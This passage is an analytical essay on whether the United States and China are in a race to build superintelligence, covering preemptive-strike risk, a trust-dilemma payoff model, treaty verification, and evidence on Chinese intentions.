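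Rivals may also respond less strongly than these theories predict. Rendall and colleagues think politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it. The researchers find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. They add that the AI competition could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

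Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show that a state will strike data centres, but Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent attacker. If he is right, a lead in AI brings less power than Amodei fears, and rivals have less reason to panic.

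A government that plans to attack before its rival gets too far ahead also has to know how far ahead the rival is, which is hard to estimate. It can't measure an AI's abilities from above, the way it can count planes and missiles. Even people who study the American lead openly give estimates ranging from three to seven months, so Beijing could easily attack too early or too late.

### Whether countries have to race

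Many advocates of a lead think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma. In that kind of game, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. They illustrate this with invented payoffs, shown here for one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
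|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual order, their printed table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round, but the text around it only makes sense with these values.)

A country does best by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is to hold back or to race. If it is unsure what the rival will do and puts the chance of the rival holding back at *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. With so much to lose from a race, even a poor system for checking on the other side might give a country enough trust to hold back.

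The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. It is low because Katzke and Futerman think that even a country racing alone would face war, loss of control or the end of its democracy. Someone who believed Amodei's hopeful picture of an "eternal 1991" might put the value at 12. Racing would then be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. Two governments that agreed on the rules could therefore still disagree about whether they faced a prisoner's dilemma.

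Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. The US government thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the government regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it should accept the 10 percent risk of losing control. Only an agreement that makes China less likely to build superintelligence would change that conclusion.

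They think inspectors could check such an agreement because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. This is harder to believe than it was in 2024, because commercial models now help to build their successors. The same data centre and model can serve customers one hour and automate AI research the next, so an inspector would need to see what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

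Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. They argue that armed forces want the dangerous abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without a way to verify a treaty, each side would suspect the other of cheating. In contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to describe how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

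Racing can also change how much danger officials will accept. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials afraid of losing to a rival would tolerate a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of AI. Tegmark made much the same complaint about Amodei's first plan.

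### Whether China is racing

All of this matters less if only one side is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, examined the claim that China is racing to reach superintelligence and use it to gain lasting dominance. He concluded, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that this claim was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

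Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't yet seem bent on such a race. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. At least in public, China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence before the United States. They note that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Chinese companies also tend to give away their best models, which makes a secret race seem less likely.

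This evidence is limited because a government racing in secret would try to look as if it weren't, and companies that are behind have commercial reasons to give models away. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a race already exists. They write that governments see AI as a route to military dominance, which is "stoking a bitter race to maximize AI capabilities", and that many of the most powerful companies are already funding projects to build superintelligence. Their argument rests mostly on how states tend to behave when they feel threatened, rather than on evidence of what Chinese leaders have decided. The Chinese military procurement documents that ETO studied are more direct evidence, but an army can want better AI for drones and intelligence even if its government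 has no plan to reach superintelligence first.

China and the United States are clearly competing over chips, customers and military uses of AI, but the evidence that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence is much weaker. Amodei's case for a lead doesn't strictly depend on such a race. A Chinese company could build powerful AI simply to beat its competitors, and the Communist Party could then take control of it, so his premises about power and authoritarian rule would be unaffected.

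His limit on slowing down depends more on how hard China is racing. If China is mostly following, and partly by copying, American companies could slow down for longer before it overtook them. If it is sprinting, they have less time than the public estimates suggest. A mistake in either direction could be harmful, but only the assumption that China is racing could make itself true. If the United States acts on that assumption, China might well start racing, because controls and talk of dominance give Beijing a reason to treat superintelligence as a matter of survival.

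Beijing's next moves should make its intentions easier to judge. The case that China is racing would be far stronger if Beijing told its companies to stop releasing their models, pooled their chips in one project and restricted where their researchers could travel. Pooling chips would be the strongest evidence, because companies might also stop releasing models for commercial reasons.
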